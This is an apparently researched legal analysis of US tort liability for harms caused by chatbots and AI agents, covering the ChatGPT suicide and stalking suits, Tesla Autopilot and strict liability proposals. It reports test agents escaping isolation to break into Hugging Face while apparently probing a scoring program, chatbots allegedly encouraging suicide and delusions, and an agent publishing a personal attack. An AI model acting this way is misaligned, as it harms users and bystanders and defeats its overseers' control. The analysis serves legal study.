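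In October, besides the suit over Wan Bowen's death, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversations with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. The Habib family is suing over the death of their son Mathias in April 2026, after philosophical conversations in which the chatbot allegedly romanticised death. His father, Charbel, told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A Canadian mother has also sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so that state's judges may influence what it pays for harm in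 many countries.

In December the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, so a jury trial is probably a long way off. Discovery and the choice of test cases will follow the court's ruling on that question. In the Los Angeles social media cases, 29 months passed between Judge Kuhl's ruling on the product claims and the first verdict. At that pace, a ruling in January 2027 would lead to a verdict in June 2029.

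### Would the death have happened anyway?

A defect is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. California judges tell jurors to ask whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It generally isn't if the same harm would have occurred anyway. The plaintiff has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury.

OpenAI's evidence that Adam had been suicidal for years helps it here but isn't decisive, since many people with suicidal thoughts never act on them. The 100 referrals suggest that another crisis-line number would have made no difference. But the Raines say that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations or alerted someone, so the jury must decide what would have happened if it had. The Raines' best evidence is the message in which Adam hoped that someone would stop him. If he had left the sign and his mother had seen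 it, she could have acted.

A death is easier to link to ChatGPT's encouragement than to the information it gave. Adam could probably have found the same information with a search engine, so OpenAI can argue that refusing to provide it would not have prevented his death. That argument is weaker for the encouragement, because a search engine would not have told him to hide his plans from his family.

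Mathias Habib's family has a simpler argument about his past. Tech Justice Law says he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This removes the obvious alternative explanations, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused his death, because suicidal teenagers often hide their distress.

Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a developer that injures an unusually vulnerable user must pay for the full injury, even if a less vulnerable person would have been unharmed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a Californian with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT pushed him deeper into his delusions. The rule would help him, but he can recover only for what the chatbot made worse, and his doctors may find it hard to separate that from his illness.

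The more-likely-than-not rule can also make developers pay too little or too much. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever a chatbot said. Suppose that 10 people in a group would have died without the chatbot and that 15 died with it. The chatbot caused 5 of the 15 deaths, so on these figures alone there is a one-in-three chance that it caused any particular death, and every family loses. If 25 had died, the chatbot would have caused 15 of the 25 deaths. Every family could then win, and the developer would pay for 10 deaths it didn't cause.

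Chat logs reduce this problem because they contain evidence about the particular user. The Raines have months of their son's messages, while the families of people who died after taking a drug often have little more than statistics.

### Does suicide break the chain?

Proximate cause is harder for the families to prove. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that relieved others of liability for the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The Supreme Court held that the railway's negligence was not the proximate cause of his death.

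Courts have since made several exceptions. The one for hospitals and jails depends on custody, so it doesn't help Adam's parents, just as it didn't help Sewell Setzer's mother. The nearest California precedent about people who only give advice is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a 24-year-old man sued the pastors who had counselled him before he killed himself. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer suicidal people to a professional, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering help. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is in the same position as the pastors. But the pastors were not accused of encouraging the suicide, and they didn't sell a product to millions of people.

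Another exception covers defendants who cause the state of mind that leads to suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a man had killed himself after the defendants allegedly threatened and humiliated him. A California appeal court distinguished between careless and intentional wrongs. Someone who carelessly causes a mental illness is liable for a suicide if the illness left the victim unable to understand or resist the act. Someone who intends to cause serious distress is liable if it was a substantial factor in the death, even if the victim could have resisted. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to distress its users, so the families would have to meet the stricter test for carelessness. Chat logs that show careful planning over several weeks could weaken their case, because OpenAI would argue that the user understood and chose what he was doing.

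The families could also use a broader principle, that an intervening act does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it made that act more likely. Someone who leaves a loaded gun with a child is not excused because the child pulled the trigger. If a jury believes the Raines' claims about OpenAI's self-harm rules and its monitor, suicide was the danger the missing safeguards should have prevented. This argument fits the facts better than the other exceptions, but judges have applied the principle inconsistently in suicide cases.

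Four of the first eight suits also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. As with the licensing claim in the Wan case, breaking the law could count as negligence, but this law requires intent. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs made a similar claim. A California appeal court rejected it because the musician and his record company had not meant to cause any particular person's suicide. ChatGPT, unlike a record, replied to one person who had told it that he was suicidal. But the plaintiffs must still show that a human being, or a company acting through one, intended the suicide, which would be hard to prove of an engineer who trained a model to be agreeable.

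Suicide is not an issue when the user survives, but the user may have to prove reliance on the chatbot. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). He has to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice and that earlier treatment would have helped.

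### The user's own fault

California is one of the states that reduce a victim's damages in proportion to his fault, a rule called comparative fault. If a jury set the Raines' loss at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on Adam, OpenAI would owe at most $7 million. The Supreme Court of California extended this rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), so OpenAI could still use this defence if ChatGPT counted as a product. Jurors compare a minor with a careful child of the same age and experience, which should make them reluctant to assign much fault to a 16-year-old. They can also reduce a parent's own damages if that parent was careless.

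Misuse is a stronger defence because it can defeat the claim altogether, but only if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A carmaker must expect some drivers to speed, even if the manual forbids it. OpenAI must expect teenagers to ask a chatbot about suicide, and it can't plausibly call such conversations unforeseeable when it has written detailed rules for them. It could still argue that Adam shared the blame. The misuse defence would be stronger against an adult who spent weeks getting around the safeguards with elaborate tricks, since closing every such gap might cost far more than the harm it would prevent.

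### What the terms of service can do

OpenAI's consumer terms send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury and rule out class actions. They also state that users rely on the output at their own risk, and cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. If courts enforced all of these terms, lawsuits by users would have hardly any effect on safety.

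California courts won't enforce all of OpenAI's waiver. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), the state's Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use a contract to escape strict liability for a customer's injuries. Companies can sometimes use waivers to escape liability for ordinary negligence, as gyms and diving schools do, but usually not for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. The California Supreme Court established this in 2007, in a case about a disabled girl who drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a waiver. Because strict liability applies to products, OpenAI's waiver has a better chance if courts decide that ChatGPT is a service.

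A minor can cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If he dies in that period, California lets his heirs or the representative of his estate cancel for him, so the Raines could cancel any agreement Adam made. If they did, OpenAI could still tell the jury that Adam broke its rules, but it couldn't hold them to the $100 liability cap. Mathias Habib started using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was at most 13, so his family could make the same argument.

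Children may also use a chatbot under someone else's contract. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a 13-year-old in North Carolina who exchanged thousands of messages with Google's Gemini on her school laptop, many of them about anxiety, depression and suicide. Her parents say that Google gave families and schools no fair warning. A school that accepts Google's terms doesn't give up a pupil's claim for her own injury. She also has less protection from the market than other users do, because she can't choose a different laptop for class.

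When an adult user dies, California's appeal courts usually hold that a wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives, who can sue in court because they never agreed to arbitrate, while a survival action belongs to the user's estate and is subject to the arbitration clause the user accepted. If both claims arise from the same death, a judge may keep them together in court to avoid contradictory results. A valid waiver can hurt the family's case more than an arbitration clause, because it can remove the company's duty to the user and so defeat the relatives' claim as well.

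| Defence in California | Adult user who survives | Minor | Relatives' own claim after a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault | Reduces damages | Reduces damages, by a child's standard | Reduces damages by the dead person's share, and by a relative's own |
| Misuse | Defeats the claim only if unforeseeable | Same | Same |
| Waiver | May defeat a negligence claim, but not strict product liability or gross negligence | Minor or heirs can cancel | An adult's valid waiver can defeat the claim |
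| Arbitration clause | Usually binding | Minor or heirs can cancel | Usually not binding |

OpenAI has not relied much on arbitration in the death cases. Its support for coordinating them in a public court made a later demand for private arbitration harder to justify. Companies that aren't party to a user's contract may also struggle to enforce its arbitration clause. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, although the judge dismissed their antitrust claim.

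### Business customers and purely financial losses

Suppose a wholesaler pays $60,000 a year for an AI system that manages its orders, and a mistake by the system costs the wholesaler a $2 million contract. The economic loss rule generally bars the wholesaler from suing in tort, because it has lost only money and the mistake caused no injury or property damage. In *Seely v. White Motor Company* (1965), a haulier's new truck bounced so violently that he couldn't use it properly. The California Supreme Court let him recover his payments and lost profits, but only because the maker had broken its warranty, a promise about the truck's quality.

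The wholesaler therefore depends on its contract. Standard software contracts exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, so the wholesaler would recover at most $60,000. It could have negotiated better terms for a higher price. Since 2023, for example, the large AI companies have promised to cover many business customers' costs if someone sues them for copyright infringement over a model's output, because customers worried about copyright and suppliers competed to reassure them.

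In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't cap damages for intentional injury. A sauce company had accused its manufacturer of copying its recipe to take over its main customer. An ordinary mistake by an AI system would not count as intentional injury, so this rule would not remove the cap.

If both companies understand the risks, a cap need not make the system less safe, because the price can reflect who bears the losses. The argument is weaker for a small shop that clicks "accept" and cannot judge the model or change the contract. An individual user who loses money through a chatbot's bad tax advice has the same legal problem as the wholesaler and even less bargaining power.

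### Which harms the suits reach

American plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, often about a third, so a harm has to be large before they will sue over it. Suppose a suit against an AI developer costs the lawyer $500,000 in time and experts and has a 40% chance of success. The lawyer breaks even only if the damages would be at least $3.75 million, which means a death or a grave injury. Coordinating similar cases lowers that threshold. If $400,000 of the cost pays for work that 33 cases can share, each case costs about $112,000, and damages of about $840,000 are enough.

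Most harms that chatbots do to their users are much smaller. If a chatbot's tax advice costs each of a million people $50, the total loss is $50 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $50. A class action could combine the claims, but the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax, that companies can use arbitration clauses to block class actions. Even without such a clause, judges might refuse to let users sue as a class because they asked different questions and relied on the answers differently. A class action is more realistic when a company does the same thing to everyone. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

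Other losses are hard to measure. A student who lets a chatbot do his thinking may become worse at it, but he can't say by how much or prove what he would have learned. A lonely user may see less of her friends without ever reaching a crisis. A patient who takes a slightly wrong dose may feel tired for a month and never connect it to the dose. Some of the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October mention bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking, because a state doesn't need a badly injured victim to bring a case.

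The suits so far therefore give developers a reason to prevent self-harm, delusions and dangerous medical advice, especially where the danger is visible in a chat log. This is useful because these are among the worst harms a chatbot can do to a user. But a model that is slightly too agreeable with everyone will lead to few lawsuits, unless it also drives a vulnerable user into a crisis.

Liability also gives developers a reason to refuse too much. If a chatbot ends a conversation with a suicidal man who had nobody else to talk to, and he then dies, the log shows only a refusal and a crisis-line number. His family will struggle to prove that a longer conversation would have saved him, while the family of someone the chatbot encouraged to commit suicide can use the chatbot's words as evidence. A developer can therefore lower its legal bills by refusing to talk about suicide, even if this leads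 to more deaths. Clinicians could run a trial to find out whether refusing or continuing to talk is safer, but a lawsuit over one death can't show what happened to everyone else.

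## Claims by bystanders: duty, third-party crime and agents that act on their own

A bystander who sues an AI developer never accepted its terms of service and never misused its system, so most of the defences that work against users fail against him. His claim also matters more for safety, because he isn't a customer who can take his business elsewhere. But he has to show that the developer owed him a duty of care and, if a user attacked him, that the user's crime doesn't free the developer from liability. A user mostly doesn't have to show either.

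### When a developer owes a stranger a duty

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court removed the duty requirement for bystanders harmed by defective products. The drive shaft of a nearly new car had come loose, and the car swerved into oncoming traffic. The court let the victims in the other car claim strict liability against the maker, reasoning that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car before they choose it. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a product, this rule will help the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Greenwich, Connecticut.

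Negligence claims are harder for bystanders to win. American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, so a neighbour who overhears a threat and does nothing isn't liable. The main exception covers people who have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, but nobody warned her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns of such a threat must take reasonable steps to protect the victim.

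OpenAI can answer that a therapist knows each patient, whereas ChatGPT has 900 million users, according to Hindustan Times. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless users. It would flag 810 attackers and about 900,000 harmless users. No police force could investigate them all, and the harmless users would lose their privacy for nothing. These rates are invented, but any monitor that looks for something very rare has this problem. To deal with this, OpenAI has human reviewers check flagged accounts and decide whether to notify the authorities, according to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026).

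OpenAI can no longer rely on this arithmetic once a reviewer has read a particular account. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a San Francisco woman alleges that OpenAI's monitor flagged her former boyfriend in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. A member of the safety team then reviewed the account and restored it, although it allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was stalking. In November she reported him to OpenAI. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

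If her account is true, OpenAI knew who the dangerous man and his victim were, which makes her case the closest to *Tarasoff*. Seven families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have also sued. OpenAI's staff had flagged the killer's account before the attack, and Altman apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. But the families may still have to show that the staff knew enough for the police to act on. The victims of the Florida State University shooting have the hardest case to make about what OpenAI knew. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026).

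If a duty arises only after a person has read the conversation, a developer can avoid the duty by having its staff read fewer conversations. Similarly, a company may not test its model because a test might reveal a flaw. A court can reduce the problem by asking what reasonable monitoring would have shown, as well as what the company's staff knew.

A bystander can also argue that the developer created the danger rather than merely failing to prevent it. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict against the station because it had encouraged the race, so the family didn't need to show a special relationship. Adams's estate makes a comparable claim. According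 to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*, the estate alleges that ChatGPT told her son Stein-Erik Soelberg that his mother was spying on him and agreed that she had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

Bystanders start with less evidence than users do because they can't access the user's account. The estate says that OpenAI declined to hand over Soelberg's full chat history, and the conversations he posted online include none about killing his mother. Doe based her complaint mostly on reports about her that ChatGPT had written and the man had sent her. A lawsuit can quickly get bystanders more evidence. Within days of Doe's filing, a judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

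### When the user commits a crime

As with suicide, a foreseeable crime doesn't always excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it made that crime more likely. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington had let security lapse at a block of flats while assaults there increased, and was liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacked in the hallway.

Manufacturers are usually not liable when a criminal turns an ordinary product into a weapon. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 with a device made from fertiliser, the building's owner sued the fertiliser's manufacturers, arguing that they could have sold a version that was harder to detonate. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent the attack and that the bombers' actions broke the chain of causation.

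OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State shooting, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage the attack. But a fertiliser maker rarely learns why a customer wants its product, while a chatbot receives the customer's own explanation. The family of Tiru Chabba, who died in the shooting, alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and told him when the campus would be busiest. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Weil argues that nobody knows how to make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards against misuse.

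Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, also accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is unfit to have it. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains her theory that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted Ikner's account and didn't. Florida's leading case is *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), in which a shop sold a rifle to a drunk customer who then shot his former girlfriend. The clerk dealt with the buyer in person, whereas Joshi has to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that Ikner was dangerous. Doe has stronger facts for the same claim, because OpenAI allegedly took away the man's access and then restored it. In both cases the judge will also have to decide whether a chatbot account is something one person can entrust to another.

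In the Florida litigation, Joshi sued in May 2026, and Reese Gourley, a survivor of the FSU shooting, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Mathur-Ashton reported in November that the court had been asked to dismiss the amended complaints. The court has not yet ruled on that request.

*Gates v. OpenAI* shows how hard it can be to tell from someone's questions whether they are planning a crime. James Gates alleges that in 2025 his wife planned to poison him with ChatGPT's help. According to CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*, he says that it confirmed her unfounded fears about him, suggested doses for his weight and told her how to conceal the poisoning. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that she had presented her questions as self-protection, in case he tried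 to poison her. When she asked whether the plant she was asking about would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Someone who really feared poisoning might ask much the same questions, so a chatbot that refused them all would sometimes fail a victim. A jury would have to judge whether hundreds of conversations, taken together, revealed the alleged plan.

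Gates must first prove that his wife poisoned him. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. He could still prove it in his lawsuit, because a civil jury only has to find the poisoning more likely than not. He also claims that OpenAI intentionally caused him emotional distress, which will be difficult to prove, since no one at the company had him in mind. OpenAI says that it banned the user and gave information to the police. The suit is at its earliest stage.

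Legally, why someone gave a criminal information matters more than what the information was. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man* to murder three people. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher despite the First Amendment, largely because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. No one can say that OpenAI meant to help criminals, so the families suing it must prove negligence or a defect. Either claim requires a judge to decide that the crime was the kind of danger the missing safeguard should have prevented.

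A developer has a weaker defense in blaming the killer if he had lost touch with reality than if he coolly planned the murder, especially if the developer's product helped cause his delusions. That is the mother's estate's best argument in the Greenwich case. OpenAI can reply that Soelberg was already unwell, and Legal Newsline mentions his struggle with alcohol. No court has yet weighed these arguments. Judge Richard Seeborg's April 2026 ruling decided only that the separate federal suit by Soelberg's own estate could go ahead. Federal judges may put off a case because of a similar one in state court only in "exceptional" circumstances, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The mother's suit is waiting, with the other coordinated California cases, for a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product.

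If OpenAI loses one of these cases, the amount it pays will depend on how the state treats the criminal's share of the fault. Suppose a jury awards a victim's family $1 million for lost income and medical bills and $9 million for suffering and lost companionship. It puts 70% of the fault on the killer, who has no money, and 30% on OpenAI. California makes each defendant liable for all of the financial loss but only its own share of the rest, so OpenAI would pay $1 million plus 30% of $9 million, or $3.7 million.

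Florida normally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), about a man shot in a shop's car park, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a careless defendant could not reduce what it owed by assigning part of the fault to a deliberate criminal. Florida changed this rule in 2023 for the owners of property where crimes take place. If the old rule still covers other defendants, OpenAI would pay the whole $10 million.

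### Benavides v. Tesla

Bystanders have already won a large verdict over a partly automated car. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

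In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami valued the victims' losses at $129 million and put 33% of the fault on Tesla, making its share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The best available account of the split is 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that relays coverage by the American site Electrek.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The victims' side responds that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). The appeal was still pending in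 November 2026.

In the appeal, business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could stifle new products, according to Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability rewards companies for making safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). The compensatory damages are hard to call excessive, since Tesla would pay a third of the loss. If it expected to pay only a third every time, it would not spend $60 million on a precaution that prevented $129 million of harm. With the punitive damages, however, Tesla would pay nearly twice what the victims lost.

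The case is a limited guide to suits over chatbots, because nobody disputes that a car is a product and because McGee was careless but didn't mean to hurt anyone. A driver's inattention is the most predictable danger of a system that does part of the driving. A trade association of manufacturers argues that the verdict would wrongly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026). If the appeals court accepts that argument for a careless driver, OpenAI could make a stronger version of it in a case about a murderer. If the court rejects it, a bystander suing over a chatbot would still have to persuade another judge that a killing was as foreseeable as a driver looking at his phone.

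### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An AI agent, a system that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps, can do harm that no person intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

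Neither hurdle would be high for Hugging Face if it sued for negligence. OpenAI ran the test itself, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI created the risk. An agent isn't a person in law, so there is no criminal whose choice could break the chain of causation. OpenAI also could not use the agents' autonomy as a complete defence, because California's AB 316 denies that defence to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, as *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did. Yao reports the reply that courts can treat alignment failures as foreseeable in general, even when no one could have predicted a particular one. A break-in is also fairly foreseeable in a test of hacking skills.

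Carelessness might also be fairly easy to prove, because agents that a laboratory has isolated properly don't normally attack an outside company, just as barrels don't normally fall out of warehouse windows. Product liability would be a poor fit, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them to anyone.

The main obstacle is that the intrusion injured no one physically. A company in Hugging Face's position mostly loses staff time, investigators' fees and perhaps business. The economic loss rule, which limits disappointed customers to claims under their contracts, also stops most strangers from suing for negligence over purely financial harm. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued over customers they lost when a leak from an underground gas store drove thousands of people near Los Angeles from their homes for months. The California Supreme Court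 rejected their claims because it saw no sensible place to draw the line. If a dentist could sue for lost business, so could his suppliers and their suppliers.

Hugging Face could try to show that it suffered more than a financial loss. If the agents deleted or corrupted its files, it could call that damage to property, though judges disagree about whether data can be property in this sense. It could also claim trespass to its computers, but that requires interference that harms the computers or how they work. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a former employee who had only sent unwanted emails to thousands of Intel's staff. Trespass and the most obvious claims under the federal law against hacking also require intent, and OpenAI's engineers presumably wanted the agents to attack only the practice target.

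Hugging Face's customers would be even less likely to recover their losses. Suppose an intrusion costs the company that hosts the data $5 million to repair, and 2,000 businesses that depend on it each lose $10,000 in sales, a total of $20 million. If the economic loss rule bars only the customers' claims, the developer pays $5 million of the $25 million in losses.

Some economists defend this result because much of the lost $20 million isn't a loss to society. If half the sales went to the businesses' rivals, society lost $15 million, made up of $10 million in sales and $5 million in repair costs. Making the developer pay everyone would cost it $25 million, which is too much, but the $5 million in repair costs alone is clearly too little. New Jersey allows some claims for lost business. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), the state's Supreme Court let an airline sue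 for the business it lost when a chemical fire at a nearby rail yard forced it out of its terminal. The court did so because the airline belonged to a small group that the railway could have identified in advance. A similar rule might cover companies whose systems a laboratory's test agents can reach.

The economic loss rule leaves a large gap in deterrence, because software agents are much more likely to cause financial harm than bodily injury. Large companies may settle such losses privately, but a shop that loses a week's orders can't.

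### The case for treating advanced AI like dynamite

Weil's proposal to treat building the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity would avoid most of the difficulties of negligence. Blasting is the standard example of such an activity. To qualify under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

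He argues that the most advanced AI systems carry this kind of risk because nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. Anthropic itself wrote to California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety are still "the subject of original scientific research". A developer could therefore follow all of them and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid, in which case the developer might owe nothing under negligence law.

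Strict liability of this kind can apply even when a criminal causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies that kept the explosives liable for the damage to nearby buildings. A developer whose model helped a terrorist would be in a similar position.

Weil responds to the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that companies whose products do more good than harm could pay for the harm and continue. That assumes they can charge for most of the good they do, which may not be true.

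The "common use" condition is a more immediate legal problem for Weil, even for a claim based on training, which few companies do. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* treats the supply of electricity as common, even though few companies do it, because the wires reach almost every building. A court could easily treat AI the same way. Judges apply the condition despite Shavell's criticism of it. Weil's case is stronger for activities inside a laboratory, such as running hundreds of agents that can break into computers, because the public does not do this.

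Other limits would remain even if judges accepted his argument:

- **Whether care would have been enough.** In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that shipped it because careful handling would have prevented the leak. If better isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test, a court could say that negligence is the right rule for that accident too.
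- **The type of harm.** Strict liability covers only the danger that makes the activity abnormal. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), the noise of blasting frightened mother mink into killing their young, and the farmer lost because noise is not why blasting is unusually dangerous. A developer could be strictly liable for an agent that escaped control but not for bad advice about a rash.
- **Physical harm.** The *Restatement* rule concerns injury and property damage, so it would not by itself help a company that had lost only money.

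Weil's proposal would therefore help most with the disasters he worries about, such as an attack on a power grid. Strict product liability is a better fit for the lawsuits against OpenAI, which concern a product in everyday use.

### Dividing the bill along the supply chain

A bystander often has several possible defendants. Each controls something the others can't, which matters when a court decides who was careless.

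| Party | What it controls | Main legal ground against it | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards, release | Defective design or negligence | Someone altered or misused the model |
| Deployer | What the system can reach, and who may use it | Negligence, or liability as a seller | The flaw was in the model |
| User | Instructions and supervision | Negligence or a deliberate wrong | The system went beyond its instructions |
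| Person who modifies an open-weight model | Whether the safeguards stay in place | Negligence, or liability as the maker of a new version | The flaw was in the original |

Yao would divide responsibility between an agent's user and its developer according to how the agent was used. If the user treats the AI as a simple tool and controls each step, the ordinary rules on careless use and defective products apply. If the user sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent, the court should ask what the user authorised. Yao compares an agent that departs from anything the user could be said to have approved with an employee who leaves his delivery route to run a private errand. An employer usually doesn't pay for an accident on such a detour, and Yao would move the loss from the user to the developer through strict product liability.

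In one of Yao's examples, the victim is a bystander. In February 2026 a volunteer who maintains a piece of software rejected a contribution from an autonomous coding agent, and the agent then reportedly published an article attacking him personally. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog. The operator never asked for an attack, but he authorised the blog and gave up the chance to check the article. A court could reasonably find him careless and also ask whether the developer should have made the agent seek approval before publishing claims about a named person. The volunteer could sue for damage to his reputation, and the economic loss rule would not bar the claim.

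Yao's method depends on a log of what the person and the agent each did, so Yao wants the duty of care to require agents to keep one, as well as to check the limits of their instructions and confirm important steps. A bystander would need a court order to see the log, as Doe did. If developers could escape blame by keeping poor records, few would keep good ones, so judges should let juries count a missing log against the developer.

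In *Garcia*, Google faced liability as a supplier because it had allegedly helped to build its component into the finished product. Rinkerman notes that a supplier can also be liable if the component itself was defective. Only this second ground fits a developer that sells access to a standard model and knows nothing about a customer's plans. If a chemical plant connects a model that is not defective to its valves without any human check, the plant should pay for the harm. Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, because Garcia had alleged that Google's research showed the dangers of the technology. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, which a distant supplier rarely has.

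Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into this scheme. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run and retrain it on their own computers. The developer can't suspend a stalker's account, read the logs or withdraw an old version. A manufacturer usually isn't liable when someone substantially alters its product after the sale, unless the alteration was foreseeable. Developers can foresee that people will retrain a model to remove its safeguards, since this happens soon after most releases. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable for harm done with its open-weight model, "even in a somewhat modified form".

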